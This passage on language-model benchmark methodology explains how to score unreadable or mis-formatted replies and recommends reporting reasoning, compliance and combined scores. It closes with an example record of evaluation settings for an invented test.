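- If the provider or the grading software returned an error, the model never had a fair attempt. The evaluator should run the question again, or leave it out if that is impossible.
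- If a stop sequence, a low limit or a confusing prompt prevented the answer, the test was at fault, and the evaluator should repair it before counting the reply.
- If the model had enough room and clear instructions but still gave no answer, the reply should count as a failure.

The audit's rules follow part of this scheme. They exclude a question from both the numerator and the denominator if there is an error by the grading model, but count an empty or unreadable reply from the tested model as wrong. There were no such grading errors, so the first rule never changed a score.

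For some causes of unreadable answers, the right score is still debatable. A model that solves the problem but omits the answer tags has reasoned correctly but not followed the prompt, and a single score cannot show both.

### Matching the score to its use

A researcher who wants to know whether a training method improved reasoning should keep format failures from affecting the result as far as possible. Dropping the unreadable replies is a poor way to do this, because training often changes how many there are.

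A company that plans to connect a model to other software should instead count every unusable reply as a failure.

Even then, an unreadable answer may do less harm than a wrong answer in the right format, because software can detect only the unreadable one and ask again. In the invented test with easy and hard questions, if the software repeated each question that got an unreadable answer once, with the same chances of success, the share of usable correct answers would rise from 49.5 to about 57 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the model tended to fail on the same questions each time.

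People who read the replies themselves, such as students using a chatbot, hardly care whether the answer is in a box, so a lenient score is the better guide for that use.

#### Reporting reasoning and compliance separately

An evaluator usually doesn't know who will use a score, so it makes sense to report two. The reasoning score is the share of questions the model solves when it is allowed to finish its reply and the grader accepts any clear statement of the answer. The compliance score is the share of all replies, right or wrong, that follow the requested format. On the CTI-Bench weakness task, Gemma-4 had a reasoning score of 70.9 per cent under the common pipeline, but the released software could read an answer in only 0.2 per cent of the model's original replies.

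Srivastava and colleagues publish an instruction-following score next to accuracy, and the two can differ widely in either direction. Mistral-7B scored 96.3 per cent on instruction following but 27.7 per cent on accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.5 and 55.2 per cent. By instruction following alone, Mistral-7B would look much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it got half as many answers right.

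An evaluator who expects automated use should directly count the replies that are both correct and usable, and report their share as a third number. Multiplying the reasoning score by the compliance score doesn't give this share. In the invented test, the scores are 60 and 75 per cent, so their product is 45 per cent, but the actual share is 49.5 per cent because the model follows the format more often on the questions it can solve.

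A single run is often enough to get all three scores. The evaluator stores the replies, grades them once leniently and once strictly, and counts how many pass both. If the format may have changed the reasoning, or a length limit cut off replies, the evaluator needs a separate run to get the reasoning score, with free-text replies and a high enough length limit.

### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. The next table is a sample record for the invented test, and its settings and lengths are also invented.

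| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt and chat template | full text published; no worked examples; the model's own template |
| Stop sequences | none |
| Token limit | 2,048, including any reasoning block |
| Reply length | median 610 tokens; 95th percentile 2,048 |
| Stop reasons | end-of-sequence token 82.5%; token limit 17.5%; stop sequence 0% |
| Extractor | version 1.3, published with the stored replies |
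| Unreadable replies | 50 of 200 (25%): 35 cut off, 15 finished without a readable answer |
| Denominator | all 200 questions; unreadable answers count as wrong |
| Score | 49.5%; 66.0% of readable answers; range 49.5 to 74.5% |

A reader can tell from this record, but not from the 49.5 per cent score alone, that most of the unreadable replies ran out of tokens and that the evaluator should try a higher limit.

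The rows from stop sequences to stop reasons list the details that Verma asks evaluators to publish with every accuracy figure. The record should also include the exact version of the model, the sampling settings and the statistical uncertainty.

Researchers often omit the name and version of the program that runs the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who identified 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36 per cent named the program they used. In the same survey, one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same prompts and sampling settings.

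Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing an "evaluation pipeline card" for each task, because tasks within one benchmark can have different limits, extractors and denominators. The card describes the test, including how it treats unreadable answers and which settings are known to affect its scores. The model's name, the date and the results belong in a separate record for each run, which links to the card. They also suggest making the card machine-readable, so that a leaderboard can check whether two scores come from the same procedure before ranking them together.
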